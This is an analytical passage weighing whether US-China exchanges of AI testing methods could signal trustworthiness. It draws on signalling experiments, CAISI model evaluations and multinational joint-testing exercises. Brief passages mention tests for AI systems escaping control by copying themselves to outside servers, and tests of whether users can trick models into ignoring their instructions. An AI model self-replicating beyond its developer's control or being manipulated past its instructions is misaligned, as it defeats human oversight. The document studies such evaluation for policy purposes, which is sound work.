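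Exchanging evaluation methods without results is an almost costless act, and an exchange that lasts for years should be weighed as evidence like any other steady diplomacy. An aggressive government with enough discipline could keep it up, so the rival mainly learns that the other side has not yet found a reason to stop. The argument that the exchange can serve as a channel for costlier signals is more persuasive, but it is about what the two governments do later.

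### A cost that only cheats have to bear

According to Yoder, a credible signal must be one that would be costly to a dishonest sender, but it need not cost an honest sender anything. For example, a public promise with a heavy penalty for breaking it costs nothing to a government that keeps it. People sometimes take signalling theory to require that a credible act be costly even to an honest sender, and this mistake makes the sceptic's case look stronger than it is. The low cost of a methods exchange to a trustworthy government is therefore no objection to it, and may be an advantage.

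Yoder thinks a shortage of signals of this kind is one reason reassuring a rival is harder than threatening it. Because cooperation often leaves a state more vulnerable, even peaceful states may send only small signals, which hostile states can easily copy. Joining a methods exchange leaves honest governments hardly more vulnerable, so it avoids that part of the problem.

Sharing evaluation methods is evidence of good intentions only if an untrustworthy government would lose something by doing it. The most plausible reason it would is that it has something to hide. If it had secretly built an AI system for attacking power grids, it might not want to give its rival a good test for that ability, or to admit that it had such a test. Sharing the test would hurt it if the rival could ever run the test on the hidden system. But while the system stays secret, the government can hand over the test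 and lose very little.

Another possibility is that a government that does not test its models seriously would have nothing to share. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, judges a signal by how hard it would be to send without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Writing about AI developers, she argues that declarations of ethical commitment cannot show good intent by themselves, because they would first have to reliably accompany good behaviour. By her standard, a list of best practices is easy to fake, since anyone can copy one from a public guide. Working test software with a well-designed set of tasks is much harder to fake, but it shows competence at testing, which an untrustworthy government may also have.

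Yoder argues that arms control agreements must favour the other side to reassure it, because a hostile state would willingly sign one that improved its own position. By this standard, an even swap of testing methods would not be reassuring. A government that sent its best methods and asked for nothing back would be more likely to reassure its rival, provided that the methods were worth having.

Yoder also argues that a receiver often cannot tell which of the sender's goals explains a cooperative act. If Beijing shared tests for biological weapons because it feared terrorists, Washington would learn nothing about Beijing's aims on other subjects. A government that wanted to mislead Washington would present this narrow cooperation as proof of general goodwill.

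Yoder and Haynes have produced the most relevant evidence on how costs affect reassurance. They tested Kydd's model of reassurance on 321 people, almost all of them Purdue University undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. In each game, the software paired two players at random and secretly made each of them trustworthy or untrustworthy. The players knew whether the odds of meeting a trustworthy partner were one in three, one in two or two in three. Both chose whether to cooperate, saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type and then chose again. The second-round payoffs were always the same, with a maximum of $1. The first-round payoffs were those amounts multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2.

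In the lowest-stakes version, an untrustworthy player who cooperated in the first round gave up about 7 cents. If this led a trustworthy partner to cooperate in the second round, the untrustworthy player could gain 67 cents by exploiting it. At the highest stakes, pretending cost 67 cents for the same possible gain, so an untrustworthy player had little reason to pretend. Kydd's model therefore implies that intermediate stakes are best for building trust, because they are high enough to deter untrustworthy players but low enough for trustworthy players to take the risk.

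The players behaved roughly as the model implies. Trustworthy players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85% at the highest. Since about half of all players should have been trustworthy, a trustworthy player was less than 1.5 times as likely to cooperate as an untrustworthy one at the lowest stakes, and about 5.7 times as likely at the highest. An observer who started with a belief of 0.4 that a player was trustworthy could have reached almost 0.5 at the lowest stakes and about 0.79 at the highest, which is still short of 5/6. Exchanging methods looks much more like the lowest-stakes version, and an untrustworthy state may give up even less by doing it.

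Cooperation was also much rarer than Kydd's model implies. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at the best stakes, and at most 54% of the time even when both knew that two players in three were trustworthy. Where trustworthy players should have cooperated in the first round, they defected 43% of the time. Those who defected were too pessimistic, guessing their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80% of trustworthy pairs ended in conflict even at middling stakes. These results weaken the hope that two governments with good intentions will recognise each other by exchanging something slightly costly.

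### When free talk can be informative

Some costless messages are believable because the speaker has no reason to lie. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how this works when two parties want similar but not identical things. Suppose Chinese scientists have measured the danger of a new AI capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Americans, before hearing from them, think every value equally likely. The Americans will match their precautions to the danger they expect. Beijing would like them to be more cautious than the facts justify, by 0.1, because precautions slow down American companies.

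If the Americans believed exact figures, Beijing would add 0.1 to each one, and the Americans would soon learn to discount them. But Beijing can credibly send a vaguer message, either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The Americans then set their precautions at the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". When the true danger is exactly 0.3, Beijing would like precautions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so either message suits it equally well. It prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it tells the truth. If Beijing wanted American precautions to be at least 0.25 higher than the facts justified, no message would be credible.

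Talk can carry real information even when it requires no sacrifice, though it gets vaguer as the two sides' interests diverge. Many exchanges of testing methods could benefit from this. If both governments fear that a terrorist will use AI to make a pathogen, each wants the other's tests for that danger to work, and neither has much reason to lie about which tests do. A warning such as "this way of testing misses too much" would then be worth listening to.

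The listener, however, learns only about pathogens and tests. An untrustworthy government that also feared terrorists would send the same honest warning. Cheap talk would reveal a government's type only if each type wanted to be recognised, and an untrustworthy government normally wants its rival to think it trustworthy. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin distinguished promises that a speaker would want to keep if the listener believed them from statements that a speaker would want believed only if they were true. In the milder promise game, "I will keep the agreement" is a promise of the first sort for a trustworthy government, which, if believed, gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. But it is not a statement of the second sort. A trustworthy government that had already decided to break the agreement out of fear would also want its rival to believe the promise, since it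 would then get 2 instead of 1. The promise could help two governments that already trust each other coordinate, but a nervous government would learn little from it.

A costless act may still reveal something about intentions when a government does not know what would please its rival, because a government in that position cannot easily fake cooperation. *Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) discusses theoretical work suggesting that states can reassure each other more easily when neither is sure what the other would regard as cooperative. If Washington said nothing about which methods it wanted, and Beijing chose to offer detailed tests for biological weapons and nothing on cyberattacks, Washington could learn something about Beijing's priorities. This would work only until Washington made its wishes clear, which diplomats tend to do before a meeting.

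Experiments suggest that people believe costless messages more often than they should. *Do Liars Believe?* (Sheremeta and Shields, 2012) reports a game in which players had partly shared interests. When the truth was unfavourable, 60% of senders still sent a favourable message, but 67% of receivers invested after a favourable message. In the sunk-cost version of Quek's 2017 experiment, 54% of respondents found the costless threat credible. In his earlier games for money, a costless threat deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in a laboratory at MIT.

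People also seem to be poor at using costs to tell senders apart. In Quek's earlier games, published as *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), senders were more likely to pay a sunk cost when he had made them highly resolved, as the theory implies. Receivers, however, were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. In *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley 2024), by contrast, recipients trusted promises more often when the sender had put more effort into making them, but those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. An exchange that took years of meetings might therefore give officials on both sides a confidence in each other that the effort did not justify.

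A methods exchange has an advantage over pure talk because the rival can check part of it. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) ran experiments in which a sender made a claim with two parts and the receiver could verify only one of them. Receivers did better with this evidence than without it, and did about equally well whether they or the sender chose which part to check. Similarly, an American engineer can run a Chinese test and see whether it works, but she cannot check whether the Chinese use it on their own secret models.

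### What a broken promise would cost

Even a government with no affection for its rival might avoid cheating to protect its reputation. Patell and Guest describe two ways a good reputation could help. A rival may be readier to believe a state with a record of restraint, and it may also reason that the state will not want to ruin that record. Political scientists call the penalty a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment an "audience cost", whether voters or foreign governments impose it.

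Yoder doubts that audience costs work as well for promises as for threats. Voters often punish a leader for backing down from a threat because it makes him look weak. A leader who breaks a promise of restraint to a disliked rival may look tough, and hawkish voters may approve. Allies might object because they would wonder whether he would keep his promises to them, but only if they disapprove of his hostility towards that rival and could turn to another partner. Neither condition is safe to assume for American promises to China about AI.

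Patell and Guest cite an experiment by Takei (2025) as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. In May 2024, Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up could count as breaking that country's earlier commitment to peace. Respondents then rated how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments on a four-point scale. Those who had read about the earlier commitment rated China 0.40 points lower than the others did, and the share who expected to believe China was 18 percentage points lower. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the 5-percentage-point fall in the share could have been due to chance.

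Breaking a promise does damage a rival's reputation, at least among American respondents, and apparently more than it damages an ally's. But learning of the broken commitment did not make them significantly less willing to work with either government. A state that expects others to keep cooperating with it after it cheats has less reason to worry that they will stop believing its promises.

The rival also has to know that the audience cost exists. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* reports a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, who correctly perceived that a leader threatening their country would suffer politically at home for backing down. This experiment, too, was about threats, and it is less clear that Americans would expect Chinese leaders to suffer politically at home for breaking a promise to Washington.

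The larger problem with a methods exchange is that it commits a government to very little. A government that has promised only to explain its testing methods can keep its word by sending an old version, or one that omits the most effective prompts, and can plead an oversight if someone notices. A public pledge to test every leading model with the shared methods before release would give other governments something to hold it to, and CSET's examples suggest that tying hands could start with such a pledge. Other governments could enforce it only if they could find out whether the tests had taken place, and they would need more than a description of the methods to do that.

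### From respondents to governments

It is debatable how far these results apply to states. Yoder and Haynes, whose subjects were students, argue that if students are worse at strategic reasoning than foreign ministers and still respond more strongly to costlier signals, then ministers probably do too. By the same logic, ministers might come closer to the high rates of cooperation in Kydd's model, so the low rates among students are weaker evidence of how ministers would behave. Yoder and Haynes still think the optimists must now show that real policymakers behave differently.

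Direct evidence about leaders is limited. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved members of the Israeli parliament thought a state was, as they did for the general public. This conflicts with Quek's finding that receivers in his games ignored sunk costs. One possible reason is that people notice a signal's cost more when they read about it in a story than when they are playing a game with money at stake and must decide whether to back down.

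*Quick on the Draw* notes that most experiments have tested how people respond to hostile signals, and few have tested reassuring ones, the kind relevant to this question. It also reports that people found costly signals credible only under certain conditions. Of the experiments described here, the one by Yoder and Haynes comes closest to an exchange between wary rivals, but its largest second-round prize was a dollar.

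Governments differ from individuals in ways that could make them better or worse at judging a rival's intentions. They have intelligence agencies that can look for other evidence, and time to compare a rival's words with its conduct. But they also have officials whose careers depend on assuming the worst, and who can veto a conclusion most of their colleagues accept. An experiment with individual respondents cannot settle which effect is larger.

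Experiments are best at showing how people interpret a signal whose cost they already know. Yoder and Haynes could tell every player how many cents a cheat would lose by pretending to cooperate. No one can give Washington or Beijing the equivalent figure for sharing testing methods, but that figure determines whether an untrustworthy government would share them as readily as a trustworthy one. To estimate it, they would have to look at what the methods contain and what a government gives up by sharing them.

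## What sharing a method costs, and what it gives away

Governments often keep their methods for testing AI systems confidential, as well as the results. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, wrote that it kept the details of its methodology confidential because people could use them to manipulate the tests. An American executive order of June 2026 goes further, setting up a process for measuring the cyber capabilities of leading models and making the benchmark secret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) attributes the secrecy to a worry that published thresholds could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive cyber operations.

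This caution is hard to reconcile with the sceptic's assumptions that a state loses nothing by sharing its methods and that a rival learns nothing from them about what the state's systems can do. But showing that states lose a lot by sharing would refute the sceptic only if an untrustworthy state would lose more than a trustworthy one.

### How a shared test can hurt the giver

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks for a state that cooperates with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation may advance the most capable AI systems in general, including their dangerous abilities. It may help the rival's systems more than the state's own. It may expose secrets about other technologies that matter to national security. It may also give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

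Evaluation carries little of the first risk, because measuring a system does not improve it. Developers can still end up competing to beat a difficult test, though Bucknall and colleagues think this could be useful if the test measures safety.

Helping the rival is a more serious risk, and elicitation techniques are the clearest example. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the phrase in their standing instructions. If a government's testers found an equally simple way to get a model through a long cyberattack and shared it, a rival could start using it the same day. How much the rival gained would depend on whether its own testers had already found the technique, which the government sharing it usually cannot know.

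A scored test helps more slowly. A team building an AI system to attack power grids will try many changes, most of which make little difference. With a good test, it can see that one change raised the average from 14 completed steps to 16, and keep that change.

The third risk, that the test itself contains sensitive information, depends on the subject. Testers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate what an AI system could do to it, and a realistic simulation would include some of that knowledge. In biology, the answer key can be hazardous because it has to include the correct dangerous step to mark a model's answer. Tests for false or biased content avoid the problem, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could concentrate on those. But rival governments fear other dangers from each other's systems more.

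In at least one field, the United States has found a way to share a method without sharing the secrets used to develop it. Asia Society reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to assess Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. The agency and Anthropic have also built classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are receiving the methodology through an industry body. However, the classifiers are a safeguard and not a test, and the recipients are mostly American companies.

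The fourth risk is small as long as each side tests only its own systems. It grows in joint testing exercises because each side may need privileged access to the other's testing systems and models. Writing test questions together carries limited risk.

Across all four risks, Bucknall and colleagues judge evaluations and infrastructure harder for rivals to cooperate on than protocols and research into verification, though they do not think states should avoid the harder areas. They consider protocols safe because drawing one up mostly means writing down what both sides already know. Neither side has to reveal anything private, so a sceptic would say that a protocol proves nothing.

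Even sharing only protocols carries risk, because states and companies use international standards to advance their own interests. World Trade Organisation rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors largely pushed through telecommunications standards that favoured them, and the rules then gave them cover to enforce those standards on international companies in China. The researchers regard such misuse as the exception, but a government negotiating a common testing procedure would still want to check that the token budget and scoring rules did not favour the other side's models.

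### What the giver may disclose by accident

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) considered what American and Chinese experts could safely discuss in unofficial dialogues. They separate two harms. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities, which is close to the second risk above. The other is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a rival learns how capable a country's systems are when that country's government does not want it to know.

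Disclosure can hurt a country whether it reveals a strength or a weakness. A rival that learns how strong the country's AI cyber defences are might invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete somewhere else, and one that learns of a weakness can target it. A rival may also act more boldly simply because it is less uncertain about what it faces. Guest and Williams think participants might reveal such information by accident while discussing something else, or deliberately because they believe it would build trust. A scientist who revealed it deliberately might well gain a foreign colleague's personal trust but make her own government less willing to send anyone to the next meeting.

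Guest and Williams also divide tests by whether they measure offensive or evasive capabilities. Offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build biological weapons, could help a rival attack. Evasive capabilities would help an AI system escape human control, for example by copying itself to a server its developer does not run. They consider it safer to share details of tests for evasive capabilities, since it is hard to see how a rival could use a system it cannot control as a weapon. But they note that METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, has studied whether models can replicate autonomously, and that this work might help anyone trying to build a better AI agent.

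Their other reason for withholding offensive tests is that a state may prefer its rival to be bad at measuring the rival's own offensive systems, because a government that does not know what its weapons can do will find it harder to plan to use them. This conflicts with the hope that better testing makes everyone safer. Sharing offensive tests could still be in a state's interest if its rival seemed likely to cause an accident and unlikely to attack. A government therefore needs to judge its rival's intentions before deciding whether to share them.

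### The layers compared

The next table applies these considerations to the six layers of methodology. The entries are inferences for the case where each state tests only its own systems.

| Layer | What it costs the giver | Would an untrustworthy state pay less? | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | A little staff time | No, but only because both pay almost nothing | What the other side means by its words |
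| Written procedures | Staff time, and the risk of agreeing to rules that suit the rival's models | Perhaps slightly, since it can follow the rules in public and ignore them in secret | How carefully the other side says it tests |
| Test software | Almost nothing if the program is already public; otherwise a rival may find weaknesses in it | About the same | Whether the program works, which it can check |
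| Task set | The tasks lose value once the rival can train on them; some contain secrets or help a rival build weapons | Less if it sends old tasks; more if it was relying on the ability they measure | Which dangers worry the other side, and roughly how hard its tests are |
| Elicitation techniques | The rival's models may improve at once | More, if it hoped to exploit the lead that the techniques give it | How to get more out of its own models, and a hint about the giver's |
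| Danger threshold | Nothing if vague; freedom of action if precise and public | More if people at home can enforce it; otherwise about the same | Where the other side says it would stop |

Giving away test tasks lets developers train on them, a drawback that is easy to underestimate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the American government's main body for testing AI models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, on nine benchmarks, including two that it calls "held-out and uncontaminated", meaning developers could not have trained on them. One of those two is PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built.

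DeepSeek's model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, and 44% on PortBench, a private test of the same kind of skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%. DeepSeek may have trained on the public questions, but PortBench may also be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, since OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini fell slightly further, from 73% to 41%. Either way, the private test showed CAISI a much wider gap between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 than the public one did. If CAISI gave the PortBench tasks to Beijing, Chinese developers could train on them, and CAISI would have to build another test to be sure of its next result.

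This is a real cost, and it would recur with every new set of tasks the giver shared. But it would be about the same for a trustworthy American government as for an untrustworthy one, so it would not help Beijing tell which it was dealing with. An untrustworthy government could also save money by sending tasks it had already retired, and Beijing could not easily detect this.

Records of actual test runs are riskier still to share. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts AI companies show to outside evaluators might reveal information about particular pathogens, weaknesses in safeguards, or "scaffolding" methods (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools). It suggests that companies remove sensitive passages, give high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security, or have evaluators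 sign non-disclosure agreements. Most of this would not work between Washington and Beijing. No court could enforce a non-disclosure agreement between them, and the recipient's strong security does little to help when the recipient is the threat. The remaining option is to remove the sensitive passages, which are often the ones a rival would learn most from.

States have the most to hide when they use AI for their own purposes. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that they have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data, models and evaluation standards they use in diplomatic, intelligence and security work. A test of how well a model picks targets for a cyber operation would reveal far more about a government's plans than a test of whether a member of the public could misuse a chatbot. The targeting test is also much less likely to be on the agenda.

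### Why safe sharing is uninformative

The layers of an evaluation method that are safe to share tend to be ones any state would share, so sharing them reveals little about a state's intentions. The layers that could reveal more are dangerous to share.

Suppose a government expects to gain 3 from sharing an elicitation technique, counting both the methods it gets in return and the goodwill. If the rival is untrustworthy and exploits the technique, the government loses 10. An untrustworthy government loses a further 4 by sharing, because it gives up a lead it hoped to exploit. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is untrustworthy. The expected loss from sharing, before counting the gain, is then 10*q* for a trustworthy government and 10*q* + 4 for an untrustworthy one.

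When *q*, the estimated chance that the rival is untrustworthy, is 0.2, sharing costs a trustworthy government 2 and an untrustworthy one 6. The benefit is 3, so only the trustworthy government shares, and sharing is excellent evidence of good intentions. When *q* is 0.6, as it is for Washington's initial view of Beijing in the earlier example, the costs rise to 6 and 10, and neither type shares. On these numbers, a trustworthy government will share only if it thinks the rival is less than 30% likely to be untrustworthy. Sharing a technique can therefore strengthen existing trust, but two governments that start out too suspicious of each other won't share at all.

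They could share something less dangerous, such as a technique that is a year or two old. But as a technique becomes less harmful, sharing it also reveals less about whether the giver is trustworthy. If the possible damage falls from 10 to 2 and the untrustworthy giver's extra loss falls from 4 to 0.8, the losses from sharing at *q* = 0.6 are 1.2 for a trustworthy giver and 2 for an untrustworthy one. Both are below 3, so both types share and the rival learns nothing about which type it faces. A glossary of testing terms is the extreme case, with both the possible damage and the extra loss close to zero.

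The example assumes that an untrustworthy state that shares its techniques has a lead to lose. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. If that is roughly true of Chinese models in general, an untrustworthy Chinese government would give up less by sharing its techniques than an untrustworthy American one would, so Washington could infer little about China's trustworthiness from such a gesture. Sharing by the United States would be better evidence of its trustworthiness, but also more dangerous for it.

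The dilemma may not hold in every case. The risk could be low enough for a cautious honest government to accept but still too high for a dishonest one, as with the middle stakes in Yoder and Haynes's experiment. But such cases are hard to find in a methods exchange, because both losses usually come from the same source, the technique's usefulness to the rival. It would be more promising to look for disclosures that harm a dishonest government considerably for some other reason.

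### Disclosures that would hurt a cheat more

A government might build trust by admitting a flaw in its own tests. Suppose American testers discover that their automatic scorer misses dangerous biological advice when a model gives it in Chinese, and they tell Beijing before anyone else notices. An honest government would suffer some embarrassment, and some danger until it fixed the scorer. A government that was hiding a dangerous system, and wanted its rivals to believe that its models had passed every test, would be giving them a reason to doubt it. Beijing could check the reported flaw by running the scorer on a few Chinese examples.

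General admissions of weakness are not informative, because scientists and companies already make them in public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". It cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in some of their models. An informative admission would have to reveal a specific flaw that the rival did not know about and that is relevant to a danger the rival cares about. Even then, a cheating state could admit a flaw in its biology tests while hiding a cyber programme, so the admission would be modest evidence, but better than a list of best practices.

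The other candidate is a method that restricts what the sharing government can do at home. For example, a public law could bar companies from releasing any model that scores above a stated level on a named test, with outside auditors running the test. Sharing the text with a rival would be no sacrifice in itself, but a government that meant to race ahead would have to slow its own companies down or break its own law in public. One that meant to be careful anyway would lose little. Such a law would constrain a government much more than a promise at a summit, but it would do little about secret military systems, which a government would almost certainly exempt.

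The American order of June 2026 falls well short of this. Asia Society describes it as the first American framework for classified evaluation of frontier models on national security grounds. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Because the benchmark is secret, neither Beijing nor American voters could tell whether a model had crossed its threshold. CSET warns of this tension between security and the transparency that signals need. Some people in the United States also see even voluntary review as the start of a licensing system, and their opposition would make a binding law politically difficult for any American government to pass, whatever its intentions towards China. Beijing would therefore learn more from seeing the government obey the law when that was inconvenient than from seeing the law pass.

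### What a test suggests about the systems behind it

Sharing methods can also give a rival clues about capabilities. Guest and Williams observe that if one side mentions that a developer has begun red teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses) for a particular danger, the other may conclude that the developer's systems could plausibly pose it. A sudden increase in precautions could have the same effect, as could advice that makes sense only for very capable models. If American testers explained how to keep a model from losing track of its plan halfway through a week-long cyberattack, Chinese testers would reasonably suspect that the Americans had a model that could keep going for a week.

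Sharing a test can change a rival's estimate of what the sender has built without settling the question. Suppose Beijing thinks it 30% likely that the United States has an unreleased model that can take over a well-defended network, and then receives a test designed to measure that ability. Washington might build such a test with probability 0.8 if it had the model, and with probability 0.4 if it did not, since good testers prepare in advance. Beijing's estimate should then rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46%, which still leaves it slightly more likely than not that the model does not exist.

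Several features of testing stop Beijing from doing much better than this. British rules let test builders show that a test can be completed by having a human do it, so a working test doesn't imply that any model can pass it. A state might also send harder tests than it needs in order to look stronger, or easier ones to look weaker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that results also depend on assumptions that test designers often leave unstated, such as the tools available in the laboratory, the participants' experience with AI, and how long they have. A rival could have every question in a biology test and still not know whether the testers gave a model to novices for an afternoon or to trained biologists for a month.

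Gaps in what a state sends are also hard to interpret. If Washington sent Beijing tests for biological weapons but none for chemical ones, Beijing might suspect that Washington was hiding something. But Washington might have few chemical tests to send, because evaluators everywhere have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

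Danger thresholds can give away more than tasks do, because a rival can combine them with a government's visible actions. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that it will delay any model that takes over a test network in three or more of ten attempts. If the next American model comes out on schedule, Beijing can infer that it succeeded at most twice, even though Washington shared only the rule. But the inference works only if Beijing already believes that Washington follows its own rule. If the release is late, Beijing also has to rule out ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

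Even shared results would leave much uncertain about a model's risks. The Singapore Consensus holds that most AI risk evaluations are biased towards underestimating the worst case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate risk, partly because few studies have measured how AI affects actual weapons development. Both can be right, because a test may miss abilities that better elicitation would reveal, while a good score on a written test may translate poorly into success in a laboratory. A rival that had only the questions would face both uncertainties without knowing the score.

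Wrong inferences may be worse than none. Guest and Williams suggest that security officials often make worst-case assumptions about rivals, which would lead them to overestimate what the other side has. If Beijing took a precautionary test as proof of a working cyberweapon, it might speed up its own programme in response to a system that did not exist. The Americans could try to prevent this by explaining why they built the test, but Beijing would have little reason to believe an explanation it could not check. Guest and Williams are unsure whether leaks at unofficial talks would make overestimates more or less common. They propose that participants compare notes afterwards to see whether their impressions are skewed.

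### Models a rival can test for itself

None of this guesswork is necessary for models with public weights, and CAISI tests Chinese models of this kind without any Chinese help. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on a test of academic knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%) but scored only 40% on Cybench, a set of cyber challenges on which GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI concluded that a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. That assessment uses a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so a model 400 points behind one that solves half of its tasks would solve about one in eleven.

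No exchange of methods could have supplied these findings about a rival's systems, but they are only as good as CAISI's own elicitation, and the company that built a model may know how to get much more out of it. Beijing could arrange for a Chinese developer to show CAISI the techniques that worked best on its published model, and CAISI could confirm at once that they raised the scores. This would be a greater sacrifice for a government that wanted its rivals to underrate Chinese AI, because it would defeat that purpose. An honest government would give away less than usual, since Washington already has the model. The techniques might still work on other models, though, and if they leaked, criminals could use them on the published one.

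China has fewer opportunities to examine American models than the United States has to examine Chinese ones. American companies keep the weights of most of their leading models private and sell access to them, so outside testers cannot easily remove the companies' safeguards. Beijing therefore has to rely more than Washington does on indirect evidence, and American testing methods would be more useful to it as clues. Even if both sides shared equivalent documents, China could learn more from the exchange.

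A rival can also test published weights only after the developer has released them, and the developer or its government may be running a stronger model in private. This limit matters for the proposed talks because the exchange Bessent expects, according to The Straits Times, is about testing models "before their release". At that stage the other side has no weights to download, and can only compare what the developer's government tells it with whatever hints the tests provide.

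## The stepping-stone argument, premise by premise

People who see an exchange of methods as a stepping stone think it would make a rival's statements about its unreleased models easier to interpret. They also expect that small exchanges will lead to larger ones, that experts who work together will influence their governments, and that the governments will eventually let each other check results. If each of these four things were 70% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be only 24%. An exchange that stalled early could still be worth having if it made a rival's reports more informative.

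### Reading a rival's results

Friendly governments have already tested models together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), experts from its American, British and Singaporean members tested the same published model, Llama-3.1 405B, in October and November of that year. They met weekly and used three public sets of questions, one of which contained school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points. When they shared code and output logs, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted final answers differently. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

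Three teams ran the same model on a reading test that included unanswerable questions, and their scores differed because of how they prompted it, not because of errors. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. If the three countries had agreed to act on any model that scored above 80, only the American result would have required action.

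These results support the claim that a score means little to someone who does not know the method. But the three teams, although they documented their settings as they went, found the cause of the maths discrepancy by comparing code and logs of the model's answers, and such logs are findings rather than methods. Two rivals who shared only descriptions of their methods could easily have missed the cause.

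To get around this, Washington and Beijing could each run the shared test on the same open-weight model, exchange the full logs and fix any discrepancies, without disclosing anything about their unreleased systems. If their scores then matched, each would have some reason to think that a later score from the other side meant roughly what the same score would mean in its own tests. The match would be less reassuring for a much more capable model, which might need different prompts.

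Later rounds included more countries, though not the United States. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages to see whether they would help with crimes, privacy breaches or copyright violations, and whether users could trick them into ignoring their instructions. A third AI model judged the answers, and then people from the participating institutes did. The AI judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese.

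The human judges did not always agree either. South Korea's four reviewers differed significantly in several cases, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. Some questions also meant different things in different countries. One prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, whose institute was judging the answers. Partners could sort out such problems by talking, and the participants did refine their definitions as they went. The United States and China would probably run into more of these problems, some of them political.

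It also matters who runs a joint test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in this round as "extractive collaboration". Kenya's institute judged the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests, and had no documented right to. Among partners this is mostly a fairness problem, but between rivals it would defeat the purpose of building trust, because a government that cannot repeat a test has to take the other side's word for the result.

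The same nine participants then tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that AI judges disagreed with humans even more often than before. Depending on the language, the better of the two judges disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36% of tasks. Some disagreements were about what counted as safe. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans counted it as a failure and some AI judges counted it as a pass.

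In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, British, European and Australian testers ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking challenges. They each started with the same settings, including ten attempts per challenge and a 2.5-million-token budget, then varied something. Changing the prompts or removing one of the tools had no significant effect on success, and doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes. The choice of challenges mattered far more. This suggests that rivals who agreed on the tasks might be able to tolerate small differences in procedure. But Mythos Preview kept improving up to 100 million tokens in the British network test, so a protocol that fixed the budget at 2.5 million would have badly underestimated it. Two governments with a common protocol would have to keep revising it.

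Sharing a test also means sharing its faults. A keyword search found signs of problems in the simulated environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues warn that such faults may have led testers to underestimate success rates. If two governments had used the same faulty files, their scores would have agreed, and each might have taken that as confirmation.

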